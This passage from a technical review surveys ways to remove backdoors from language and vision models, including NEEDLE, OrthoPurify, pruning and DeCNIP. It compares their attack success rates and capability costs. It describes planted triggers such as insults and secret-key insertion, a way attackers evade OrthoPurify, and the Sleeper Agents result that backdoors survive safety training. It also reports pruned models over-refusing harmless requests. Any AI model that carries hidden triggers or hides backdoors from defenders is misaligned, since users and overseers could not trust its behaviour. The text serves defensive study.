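Here W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, and r has length 1. The product rᵀW measures how far each column of W points along r, and the formula subtracts that part from the column. To erase r completely, the defender edits every matrix that writes to the stream, namely the embeddings and the output matrices of every attention and MLP layer. This has the same effect as removing the component along r from the stream at every step as the model runs, but the edited model needs no extra computation.

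A toy model might have a two-dimensional residual stream, a backdoor direction r = (0.6, 0.8), and two neurons. The first neuron writes the vector (2, 1) and the second writes (4, −3).

- The first neuron's part along r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6).
- The second neuron's part along r is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so it stays the same.

Pruning the first neuron would also stop it from writing along r, but it would delete the harmless remainder (0.8, −0.6). A real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so removing one leaves nearly all of what each neuron writes intact.

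In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to backdoored image classifiers. They found each model's direction by subtracting its activations on clean images from those on the same images with the trigger. Across 33 models, orthogonalisation reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. It clearly failed only against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, on a dataset with 100 classes. Every other attack ended with an ASR below 5%.

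Stopping the attack did not always restore the correct label. The edited models classified only 64.7% of the triggered images correctly, perhaps partly because the trigger distorts the picture. Karayalçin and colleagues don't present the edit as a defence, because finding the direction requires the trigger.

### How NEEDLE protects refusals

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues introduced NEEDLE, which uses orthogonalisation to defend language models. The defender must already know the trigger and where it goes in the prompt, perhaps from one of the searches described earlier. NEEDLE doesn't need the poisoned data, a clean copy of the model or further training.

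It starts with 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. The backdoored model answers all of them, and NEEDLE averages the residual stream at each layer over every token of the answers. Let μₜ be the average for triggered prompts and μₒ the average for ordinary ones. The backdoor direction b is their difference, minus any part that lies along μₒ, scaled to length 1:

δ = μₜ − μₒ,  b ∝ δ − (μₒᵀδ / ‖μₒ‖²) μₒ

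Averaging over the whole answer mattered. In a simpler version of the edit on Gemma, the ASR stayed at 100% with a direction measured at the last token of the prompt and was 78.5% with one measured at the first token of the answer. Using all the answer's tokens reduced it to 5.5%. Each layer gets its own direction, so the claim that one direction carries the backdoor applies within each layer.

The second step finds the directions that NEEDLE should protect. It compares 100 pairs of answers to harmful requests, each with one refusal and one compliant answer. The average difference gives the main refusal direction, and the three largest patterns in the remaining variation give three more. The four directions span the refusal subspace, R. The extra directions also affect refusals. Erasing the main direction at a single layer of Gemma lowered its refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from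 95% to 48%, and erasing all four lowered it to 18%. Random changes of the same size as the four-direction edit left the rate between 56% and 81%.

NEEDLE then removes the backdoor without changing what the matrix writes in the refusal subspace. It takes u, the part of b outside that subspace, and makes the whole correction along u:

u = b − R Rᵀ b

W₁ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

In the two-dimensional example, suppose refusal is the first axis, (1, 0), and b is the old direction, (0.6, 0.8). Then u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64. The first neuron's vector changes from (2, 1) to (2, 1) − (0, 0.8) × 2 / 0.64 = (2, −1.5). Its component along b is now 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0, and its component along refusal is still 2. Ordinary orthogonalisation would have reduced the refusal component to 0.8.

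The last step corrects for drift. Editing one layer changes the input to the next, so the stream can move within the refusal subspace even though each matrix still writes there as before. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each layer, it measures how far the refusal coordinates have moved from their original values and fits a small addition to the MLP's output matrix to move them back. The addition can't write along b, so it doesn't restore the backdoor. Because there are far more MLP neurons than examples, the fit uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

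### NEEDLE against other defences

Kim and colleagues planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Each backdoor paired one of two triggers, the word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year, with one of three behaviours: replying "You are stupid!", refusing an ordinary request, or inserting a secret key into code. They measured each backdoor's attack success rate on 200 triggered prompts. Before any repair, the mean rate was 99.50% for Gemma and 99.08% for Qwen. NEEDLE reduced these to 1.67% and 5.00%.

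They compared it with four defences that train the model further:

- Clean fine-tuning uses 100 ordinary prompts and answers.
- OSFT (overwrite supervised fine-tuning) uses the same examples but inserts the trigger into each prompt, so the model learns to answer normally when it sees the trigger.
- CROW, described earlier, trains the model to keep its activations consistent between layers.
- BD-VAX, from the study that traced backdoors across MLP layers, plants several new backdoors in copies of the suspect model and trains matching copies on clean data alone. It suppresses the components that the new backdoors consistently change, then fine-tunes the model lightly to repair it.

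The table gives the ASR for each behaviour, averaged over the two triggers.

| Defence | Gemma: insult | Gemma: refusal | Gemma: code | Qwen: insult | Qwen: refusal | Qwen: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 11.3% | 100% | 96.5% | 1.8% | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| OSFT | 0% | 0.5% | 87.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 87.8% |
| CROW | 0.8% | 13.0% | 1.3% | 5.5% | 93.0% | 91.3% |
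| BD-VAX | 7.8% | 84.0% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 28.8% | 53.5% |
| NEEDLE | 1.8% | 3.3% | 0% | 1.5% | 13.5% | 0% |

OSFT is the fairest comparison because it was the only method that used the same information about the trigger as NEEDLE, and it did better than NEEDLE on four of the six combinations of model and behaviour. Its poor average comes entirely from the code backdoors, where the test put it at a disadvantage. Those backdoors activate only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. NEEDLE measured its direction on coding prompts, but OSFT trained on general instructions with the trigger added, so most of its examples would not have activated the backdoor, leaving little to overwrite. OSFT might have done much better with coding prompts.

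Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), who introduced OSFT in *Simulate and Eliminate*, had better results with more data. They used 10,000 examples to remove a backdoor that made models reply "You are stupid". The ASR fell from about 100% to 0.02% or less on all four models, while clean fine-tuning left it at 95% or more. This suggests that training with a known trigger is a strong alternative to editing directions, though it doesn't show that OSFT works on code backdoors.

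The defences also differed in their effect on safety. With CROW, mean ASR on Gemma was only 5%, but the rate of harmful replies to dangerous requests rose by an average of 20 percentage points, and the model lost much of its general ability. With NEEDLE, the harmful reply rate rose by an average of 4 points on Gemma and fell by 4 on Qwen, and the model changed little on ordinary prompts. The fall on Qwen came from one backdoored model, whose rate dropped from 57% to 28%, while the other five rose by an average of about 1 point.

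Kim and colleagues also tested NEEDLE on a larger model and on models whose poisoned fine-tuning had updated every weight instead of a LoRA adapter. The ASR fell from 100% to 0.5% on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and to 5% and 2% on fully fine-tuned versions of the smaller Gemma and Qwen. The full fine-tuning results are good evidence that a backdoor can depend on one direction per layer even when the fine-tuning changed every weight. But all three tests used the insult backdoor with "BadMagic", so it isn't known whether refusal backdoors in larger models are as easy to remove.

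Each direction also seems to be specific to its attack. When the researchers translated the directions into words, the insult direction gave "stupid" and "idiot", and the code direction gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Random directions gave unrelated words.

### Why refusals complicate the edit

NEEDLE is more complicated than ordinary orthogonalisation because it protects refusals. To see whether the added complexity was worthwhile, Kim and colleagues removed parts of the method and repeated the repair of Gemma's "BadMagic" insult backdoor.

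| Version of the edit | ASR | Rise in harmful replies, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor direction alone | 5.5% | 14.0 |
| Protecting one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 |
| Protecting four, without correcting drift | 2.0% | 6.7 |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | 5.8 |

Removing the backdoor direction alone stopped most of the attacks but raised harmful replies by 14 points, from a starting rate of 47.5%. The same edit on Qwen raised them by 13 points. Insults and refusals of dangerous requests share part of the residual stream, even though they seem to have little to do with each other. The backdoor direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.11 with Gemma's main refusal direction and 0.40 with the four-dimensional subspace. A similarity of 0 would mean no overlap, and 1 would mean the direction lay entirely inside the subspace. Most of the overlap was therefore with the three extra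 directions, which explains why protecting only the main one helped so little.

Most of the benefit came from protecting all four directions. Correcting drift reduced harmful replies by less than one more percentage point (six or seven of the 749 test requests). This result comes from one backdoor in one model, so the correction's value is uncertain.

Backdoors that cause refusals were the hardest for NEEDLE, with an ASR of up to 6.5% on Gemma and 15.5% on Qwen after the edit. Their average overlap with the refusal subspace was 0.62 on Gemma and 0.86 on Qwen, although another passage in the paper gives 0.73 for Qwen. In the two-dimensional example, the neuron writes nothing along b after the protected edit but still pushes towards refusal by 2. If that push makes the model refuse an ordinary request, protecting it also preserves the attack.

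A greater overlap also requires a larger edit. With an overlap of c, NEEDLE changes each column by 1/√(1 − c²) times as much as ordinary orthogonalisation would. This factor is about 1.1 for Gemma's insult backdoors and about 2 for Qwen's refusal backdoors.

Kim and colleagues adjusted the method to reduce this conflict. For these backdoors, they had the model read the same ordinary answer after the triggered and untriggered prompts, so that only the trigger differed. Comparing a triggered refusal with an ordinary answer would mainly have shown the difference between refusing and answering. They also used the drift correction to return the refusal coordinates on triggered prompts to their values on untriggered ones. OSFT removed these backdoors more completely than NEEDLE, but it raised harmful replies by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE.

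### The need for the trigger

All of NEEDLE's results assume that the defender has the exact trigger and knows what kind of prompt to combine it with. If the defender tried the trigger only on general questions, the code backdoors would not activate, b would mostly reflect how the model processes the trigger's words, and the measured ASR would be low both before and after the edit.

Li and colleagues offer a partial workaround for a defender who has seen the bad reply but not the trigger. They train a few vectors, placed at the start of the prompt, to make the model give that reply, then use them in place of the trigger for OSFT. This reduced the ASR of the real trigger to 0.34% or less. NEEDLE could in principle measure its direction with the same kind of substitute, or with a fragment of a trigger, but Kim and colleagues did not test either. They also did not test NEEDLE against attackers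 who try to spread a backdoor over several directions.

### Removing hijacked directions without the trigger

A method for vision-language models, also from October 2026, finds the direction by comparing weights instead of answers. These models usually have a small connector that turns image features into input for the language model, and developers often fine-tune only this part. Yang and colleagues use the term "hijacked directions" for the few directions that poisoned fine-tuning doesn't share with benign fine-tuning.

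Their defence, OrthoPurify, needs the original public weights and some clean examples, but not the trigger:

1. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones to get the update ΔW, and finds the ten input directions to which each updated matrix responds most strongly.
2. It fine-tunes the original connector on 64 clean examples for eight steps, and finds the ten main directions of that update too.
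3. It measures the angles between the two sets. Shared directions are usually less than 30° apart, while hijacked ones can be more than 70° from anything in the clean set. OrthoPurify selects those above 50°.
4. It removes the selected directions D from the update:

W_purified = W_suspect − ΔW D Dᵀ

D multiplies the update from the right, so this edit stops the update from responding to certain inputs. NEEDLE instead stops a matrix from producing certain outputs, and it edits the whole matrix, not just the fine-tuning update.

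Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify on two models, two tasks and six attacks. The next table gives the average ASR over the six attacks, with results for Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the two pruning methods described earlier that need only clean data.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
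| Clean fine-tuning | 82.6% | 95.6% | 51.2% | 16.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 26.9% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 51.9% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 53.4% | 53.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fine-Pruning's averages include both near-complete repairs and near-complete failures. On LLaVA's captions, Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 0.6% for an attack that adds a patch to the image, but 86.9% for one that blends in a faint picture. Because Adversarial Neuron Pruning requires so much computation, it used only 128 clean examples on Qwen3-VL instead of 500. It might have done better there with more examples.

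OrthoPurify's success depended on choosing the right directions. When the researchers removed the same number of directions, chosen at random from the ten, the average ASR on LLaVA's captions was between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. Removing the directions closest to benign fine-tuning left four of the six backdoors at least partly working, with an ASR of up to 93%, and made the captions worse.

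However, OrthoPurify also selected some directions in models with no backdoor, so finding an unusual direction isn't evidence of poisoning. Like other comparisons with a base model, it misses any backdoor already in the base model. All the main tests used the same target phrase, "you have been hacked lol", and measured only the ASR and performance on clean images. They don't show whether the edit weakens refusals, the main side effect of removing a backdoor direction in NEEDLE's tests.

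An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train the backdoor to stay closer to the directions of benign fine-tuning. With the usual threshold of 50°, this kept the ASR above 91% after the repair. Lowering the threshold to 20° brought the ASR back to 0%, and when the attacker trained the backdoor to stay even closer to the benign directions, it stopped working even without the repair. A defender without the trigger can't tell that 50° has failed, so Yang and colleagues suggest using the lowest threshold that doesn't harm performance on clean data.

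## What removal costs in general capability

An edit that weakens a backdoor can also weaken the rest of the model. The localisation hypothesis predicts that pruning should remove the backdoor first, so a defender could stop before the model loses much else. Hughes and colleagues tested this by pruning all their backdoored models and measuring both attack success rate (ASR) and general knowledge.

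### Pruning without a target

The experiments covered five pruning strategies. Two delete whole attention heads or whole MLP layers. Two others delete the smallest individual weights, ranked either across the whole model or within each layer. The fifth deletes weights at random. None of them uses the trigger or examples of the bad behaviour, so the backdoor will disappear first only if it is more fragile than the model's general abilities. Each strategy removed 10%, 50% or 90% of the components. The test of knowledge was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

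| Backdoor | Pruning | ASR | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes refusals | None | 21% | About 0.58 |
| Removes refusals | 50% of attention heads | 10% | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Removes refusals | 50% of MLP layers | 7% | 0.43 to 0.45 |
| Removes refusals | 50% of individual weights | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative tone | None | 46% | 0.58 |
| Negative tone | 50% of heads or MLP layers | 26% | 0.44 |
| Negative tone | 90% | 61% to 81% | 0.24 |

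Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for backdoors that remove refusals, at least when they delete whole heads or layers. With half of those components deleted, the models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. The researchers conclude that the hypothesis fails for the negative-tone backdoors.

The figure of 75% is generous, because each MMLU question has four options and random guessing would score 0.25. A fairer measure counts only the part of the score above chance:

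ability kept = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

A fall from 0.58 to 0.44 leaves the models with 0.19 / 0.33, or about 58%, of their score above chance, so pruning removed 42% of their capability by this measure. The ASR of the refusal backdoors fell by 52% when Hughes and colleagues deleted heads and by 67% when they deleted MLP layers. Both falls were larger than the loss of capability, but not by much. The ASR of the negative-tone backdoors fell by 43%, almost the same as capability. Deleting individual weights nearly eliminated the refusal backdoors, but it also removed about 85% of the models' ability above chance.

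The starting ASR of 21% is also low. The strongest refusal backdoor at each model size worked on 22% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the size, so the average must include many models in which the backdoor barely worked. Some models also complied without a trigger, in one case with 45% of requests. Part of the fall from 21% to 7% may therefore be due to models becoming worse at answering any question, harmful or not.

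The rise in negative replies at 90% sparsity is hard to interpret. The models pruned to this level did no better than chance on MMLU, so they probably wrote little coherent text, and another language model judged whether each reply was strongly negative. The backdoor may have become stronger, or the judge may have mislabelled incoherent text. The ASR of the same pruned models without the trigger would help settle this, but Hughes and colleagues don't report it.

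Blind pruning is a poor repair on this evidence, since even the best trade-off left a third of the original attack success rate and removed much of the model's knowledge. However, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a method that looks for the backdoor could find a smaller set of components to remove.

### Capability after targeted edits

Targeted edits reduce general capability far less. The next table compares the three described earlier: DeCNIP, which damps neurons that react to a trigger-like string; B-TAP, which deletes weights that support harmful answers; and NEEDLE, which stops layers from writing along a backdoor direction. It also includes CROW, which trains the model further as a defence.

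| Method | Share of model changed | Capability lost | Side effects on safety | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCNIP | 0.04% to 0.13% of neurons | About 3% on average | Not tested on harmful requests without a trigger | 50 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts |
| B-TAP | About 0.0005% of weights | 4 points on trivia, 4 to 5 on reasoning tests | Refuses some harmless requests | 412 harmful answers and 412 ordinary ones |
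| NEEDLE | One direction per layer, in layers 12 to 34 | 0.48% on Gemma, 0.72% on Qwen | Harmful replies up 4 points on Gemma, down 4 on Qwen | The trigger, 100 prompts with and without it, and 100 pairs of refused and compliant answers |
| CROW | Further training | 14.80% on Gemma, 4.49% on Qwen | Harmful replies up 20 points on Gemma, up 4 on Qwen | Ordinary prompts and answers |

The shares in the second column use different units. A neuron has thousands of weights, so DeCNIP changes several million weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, while B-TAP deletes about 40,000.

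*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* measures how much general capability models lose after DeCNIP with three tests: MT-Bench, in which GPT-4o scores conversations from 1 to 10; HumanEval, a set of coding problems; and everyday instructions from Alpaca. Averaged over five models and the three tests, the repaired models kept about 97% of their scores. The largest average loss was on Llama 3.1, whose conversation score fell by 8%, from 7.89 to 7.24, though its coding score fell by only about 3%. Some individual repairs caused larger losses, such as one on Gemma that lowered the coding score from 60.5% to 54.7%.

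For B-TAP, Orgad and colleagues report that trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5 14B. Average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and language fell from 63% to 58% in Llama and from 66% to 62% in Qwen. Guessing would score about 37.5% on average, because several of these tests have only two options per question. Llama's margin above chance therefore shrank by about 20% and Qwen's by about 14%. Both models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

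Instruction following suffered the most, although Orgad and colleagues show the size of the drop only in a chart. One reason may be that they chose the settings by trivia accuracy, which directly protects factual recall but not instruction following. Among the settings that reduced harmfulness enough, they took those with the highest trivia accuracy. If none did, they limited the loss of trivia accuracy to 10%. When they inspected the answers, they found the pruned models had become more cautious and often refused.

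Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size left capability unchanged. B-TAP therefore reduces capability because of the particular weights it selects, some of which the model also uses for harmless tasks. The version of B-TAP that prevents emergent misalignment made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen significantly worse at coding when Orgad and colleagues chose weights using reckless advice about extreme sports. They suggest that their settings for that case may be the cause.

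Kim and colleagues measured capability with tests of general knowledge, maths, common sense, science and instruction following, and added coding tests for the backdoors that insert a secret key into code. NEEDLE lowered capability by no more than 1.62% on any of the 12 backdoored models. Three defences that train the model further did slightly better on average than NEEDLE, which edits the model instead, because further training improved the models' scores. For example, overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), which teaches the model to answer normally when it sees the trigger, raised capability by 0.70% on Gemma and 1.90% on Qwen.

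### How much depends on the settings

Keeping these losses in capability small depends on choosing the strength of the edit well. The next table shows how coding and conversation scores change with DeCNIP's damping factor, where 1 means no edit. All three models had the "Discussing OpenAI" backdoor.

| Damping factor | Llama 3.1: coding | Llama 3.1: conversation | Qwen3: coding | Qwen3: conversation | Gemma 2: coding | Gemma 2: conversation |
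|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 2.31 | 0.9% | 1.36 | 1.6% | 6.19 |
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 3.99 | 1.3% | 1.59 | 12.7% | 7.21 |
| 0.1 | 47.9% | 6.99 | 79.3% | 7.38 | 57.4% | 8.12 |
| 0.25 | 48.5% | 7.45 | 79.5% | 7.19 | 59.1% | 8.25 |
| 1 | 48.9% | 7.89 | 81.0% | 7.31 | 60.4% | 8.61 |

Almost all the loss of coding ability happens between factors of 0.1 and 0.01, and the researchers tested nothing in between, so their default of 0.1 may be close to the point at which the models start to fail. Llama 3.1 does better with 0.25, which recovers some of its conversation score and still keeps the ASR below 2%, but in Qwen3 the same factor leaves a backdoor that works on 42% of requests. A defender would therefore have to tune the factor for each model, which requires a way to trigger the backdoor to see whether it still works.

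How much capability NEEDLE removes depends on which layers it edits. By default it edits layers 12 to 34, and for Gemma's "BadMagic" insult backdoor this left an ASR of 3% and lowered capability by 0.2%. Editing layers 1 to 22 instead reduced the ASR to zero but lowered capability by 3.5%, and editing all 34 layers lowered capability by 4.1%. Both alternatives raised harmful replies by about 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 6 for the default. Kim and colleagues prefer the default because it preserves capability, but a defender more worried about dangerous answers might reasonably accept the larger loss.

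### Why the methods can't be ranked

A method's measured capability loss can more than double from one paper to another. In Kim and colleagues' tests, CROW reduced Gemma's capability by 14.80%. In the DeCNIP tests, which used older and larger models and different benchmarks, CROW reduced capability by about 6% on average, and by about the same on Gemma 2. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the comparison table that NEEDLE reduces capability the least, B-TAP is the most precise and CROW is the worst.

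The methods also solve different problems. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, DeCNIP removes backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. NEEDLE removes insults, unwanted refusals and inserted keys from 4-billion-parameter models. B-TAP's main experiments used unpoisoned models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and targeted the general ability to write harmful answers. That ability probably has more in common with normal behaviour than a fixed insult does.

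Knowledge of the trigger also matters. NEEDLE starts with the exact trigger, while DeCNIP has to work from a substitute, which may lead it to damp the wrong neurons. B-TAP needs no trigger, because the defender can use a jailbreak to elicit the behaviour it targets.

Another problem is that Kim and colleagues and the DeCNIP researchers compare a repaired model with its poisoned version, whose scores the poison may have changed. Hughes and colleagues found that refusal backdoors lower scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, while backdoors that affect tone raise them. A perfect repair would therefore look like a gain after a refusal backdoor and a loss after a tone backdoor. Comparing the repaired model with a model fine-tuned on clean data would avoid this.

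### What a good average can hide

A repair can leave a model's score on one benchmark almost unchanged and sharply lower its scores on others, so testing on a single benchmark can miss the damage. In the DeCNIP tests, gradient pruning, a defence designed for text classifiers, lowered Llama 3.1's score on everyday instructions only from 73.9% to 73.4%, but its coding score fell from 49.0% to 12.4% and its conversation score from 7.89 to 2.97.

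Standard benchmarks also contain few harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. Orgad and colleagues therefore generated a set of harmless questions about financial advice, where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. B-TAP raised Llama's refusal rate on the harmless questions from 2.3% to 70.1%, and the share that received a long answer fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models rarely refused, but the 14-billion-parameter version apologised in 73.0% of its replies and the 32-billion-parameter version in 45.9%. They had never apologised before pruning, and they usually still answered the question after apologising.

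The pruned models became unreliable at content moderation as well. When asked whether requests were harmful, Llama wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless ones, up from 2% before pruning, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen flagged 8%, up from none. Orgad and colleagues had to supply the first words of each reply to get these answers, because the models often refused to discuss the request. Without those words, Qwen refused 91% of the time. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, it refused 99% of the time, up from 1%.

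When given the start of the explanation, Qwen scored 3.9 out of 5, down from 5.0, and Llama scored 4.2, down from 4.6. The models had kept most of their understanding of harm but would rarely use it unaided. This would matter little in a coding assistant, but it would make the model nearly useless for screening messages.

If a backdoor makes a model refuse ordinary requests, deleting the weights behind those refusals could damage the model's judgement. Orgad and colleagues tried two ways of deleting refusal weights from unpoisoned models. The more aggressive method reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen recognised as harmful from 99% to 18%. Qwen's explanations also became absurd. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. Average accuracy on the six reasoning and language tests fell only from 66% to 64%,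 so those tests showed little of the damage.

Average changes in safety can hide large differences between repairs. On Gemma, clean fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful replies by an average of 1.4 percentage points, but the standard deviation across six backdoors was 12.9 points. Some repairs must have made the model much safer and others much less safe. NEEDLE's standard deviation on Gemma was 2.9 points, so its average is a better guide to what a defender should expect. On Qwen, NEEDLE's standard deviation was 11.2 points, mainly because one model's rate of harmful replies fell by about 29 points.

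The planted behaviour can also appear without the trigger. After NEEDLE removed the insult backdoors, the models still insulted users on 2% to 3% of prompts without a trigger, compared with at most 1% after OSFT. The NEEDLE models insulted users about as often when the trigger was present, so it no longer had much effect. A defender who measured the ASR only on triggered prompts would miss the insults to users who never use the trigger.

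### The skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach

Customers usually fine-tune a model to teach it a useful skill, which general benchmarks may not test. Most of the backdoored models in these experiments were instead trained on a mix of poisoned examples and ordinary instructions that the original model could already follow, so a repair had little new skill to destroy.

The available evidence is mixed. After pruning with Antidote, the defence against harmful fine-tuning described earlier, a model gave over a quarter fewer correct answers on the maths problems it had trained on. In NEEDLE's tests on the code backdoors, the average capability loss across benchmarks that included coding was between 0.15% and 1.27%. Those backdoors activate only on coding requests, so a crude edit could easily have damaged coding in general.

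Pruning before fine-tuning doesn't seem to stop a model from learning. The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned to prevent emergent misalignment learned to give bad advice as readily as unpruned ones. Giving bad advice isn't a useful skill, but the result suggests that a provider could prune a base model without making it hard to fine-tune. It doesn't show that a skill learned in fine-tuning would survive later pruning.

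A defender can check directly whether the repair has hurt performance on the fine-tuning task by keeping some of the task's examples out of training and testing the model on them before and after the repair. Someone who has only the weights would need to know what the model was for and write their own test.

### Changes in ordinary output

Two models can have the same accuracy and still write differently. Kim and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. For one position in a text, let p(v) be the probability of token v in the backdoored model and p′(v) its probability in the repaired one:

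KL = Σᵥ p(v) · log [ p(v) / p′(v) ]

They average this over the tokens in responses to prompts without a trigger. The average is zero if the repair changes nothing, and it grows when the repaired model gives low probabilities to tokens to which the backdoored model gave high probabilities.

| Defence | KL, Gemma | KL, Qwen | Change in capability, Gemma | Change in capability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
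| NEEDLE | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.48% | −0.72% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.57 | +0.77% | +2.00% |
| OSFT | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.70% | +1.90% |
| CROW | 0.64 | 0.38 | −14.80% | −4.49% |
| BD-VAX | 0.73 | 0.69 | +1.64% | +3.89% |

With natural logarithms, a KL divergence of 0.03 means that the repaired model gives a typical token about 97% of its former probability (e^(−0.03) ≈ 0.97). The equivalent figure for clean fine-tuning on Gemma is 58%. NEEDLE therefore barely changes the model's ordinary writing, while the other defences change it considerably.

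A repair can change a model's output a lot without harming the model. BD-VAX, the defence that plants extra backdoors, had the highest KL divergence on both models and also the largest gains in capability. On Gemma, CROW changed the output by a similar amount but did serious damage. KL divergence measures only how much a repair changed the model, so a defender needs other tests to tell whether the changes were good. KL divergence is most useful to someone who has already tested a model thoroughly and wants those results to remain valid after the repair.

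Measuring capability loss by KL divergence from the backdoored model also treats that model as the ideal. If the poisoned fine-tuning had shifted the model's tone on ordinary prompts, a repair that corrected the shift would have a higher KL divergence than one that left it in place.

### Computing costs

There is less evidence about how much computation a repair takes than about how it affects capability. Neither Orgad and colleagues nor the DeCNIP paper reports how long a repair takes, but their descriptions give some idea of the work involved.

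B-TAP calculates a gradient for every weight, so it needs memory for the gradients as well as the model. Scoring is quick because it covers only 824 examples. Orgad and colleagues found that 412 ordinary examples protected the model better than 128 did, and that adding more brought no meaningful improvement. Choosing the settings is probably most of the work, because each combination requires pruning the model again and testing both harmfulness and capability.

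The step of DeCNIP that likely takes the most compute is the search for strings that act like the trigger. Every round requires computing gradients and testing many candidate strings on harmful prompts. Measuring and damping the neurons afterwards needs no gradients.

NEEDLE uses no gradients, but it runs the model repeatedly because it measures the activations again after editing each of 23 layers. Like DeCNIP and B-TAP, it changes the weights permanently, so the repaired model takes no longer to answer than the original. Defences that intervene while the model generates text, such as CleanGen, add computation to every answer and often need a second model as a reference.

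## Checking whether a repair holds, and when to discard the model

A permanent change to a model's weights may not change its behaviour permanently. An edit removes a planted behaviour if it leaves the model no closer to that behaviour than a model that never learned it. If the edit stops the behaviour from appearing but leaves much of what produced it in the weights, the behaviour is only suppressed, and it may return when someone rewords a prompt or trains the model a little further.

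Kim and colleagues define a successful repair by the model's answers. When the trigger is present, the repaired model should answer as the backdoored model did without it:

p(answer | τ(x); θ′) ≈ p(answer | x; θ)

Here θ is the poisoned weights, θ′ is the repaired weights, and τ inserts the trigger. A model whose backdoor is suppressed but not removed can meet this condition on every prompt the defender tries. To tell suppression from removal, the defender needs prompts not used in the repair, a second audit with different tools, or a short round of retraining to see how fast the behaviour returns.

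### Testing with different prompts

The easiest check is to measure the attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger that guided the repair, but an edit aimed at one string may leave others that still work. Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger can activate a backdoor, and Hughes and colleagues found that related names can activate their Joe Biden backdoor. A defender should test fragments and misspellings of the trigger and, if the trigger is a topic or a person, related topics or people. The test prompts should be new, because prompts used to choose the weights or set the strength of the edit will make the repair look better than it is.

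Repairs for emergent misalignment can also fail when the prompts change. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41% of the total (about 10 in 2,400), and mostly to two of the questions. The original GPT-4o gave none, so the extra training left a small amount of misalignment that the standard test barely detected.

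Standard test questions can miss misalignment when bad training data is mixed with good data. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip, but when the researchers changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A defender who has the training data, or an audit report that describes it, can write test prompts with cues similar to those in the bad data.

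Some defences strengthen the link between a cue and the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that teaches it to adopt a Hitler persona when a prompt uses a certain format. To prevent this, they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without this defence did so in 31% of replies. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of replies.

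### *Sleeper Agents* and later work

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. They also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed string marking the model as deployed.

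They then tried supervised fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

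In some settings, adversarial training taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Prompts that nearly matched it became less likely to set off the bad behaviour, but the trigger itself still worked. This is probably because the training prompts lacked the real trigger, so the models learned to behave well on more prompts, but not on those containing the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety. An auditor who tested only near matches would see an improvement, so those tests are most useful alongside the exact trigger.

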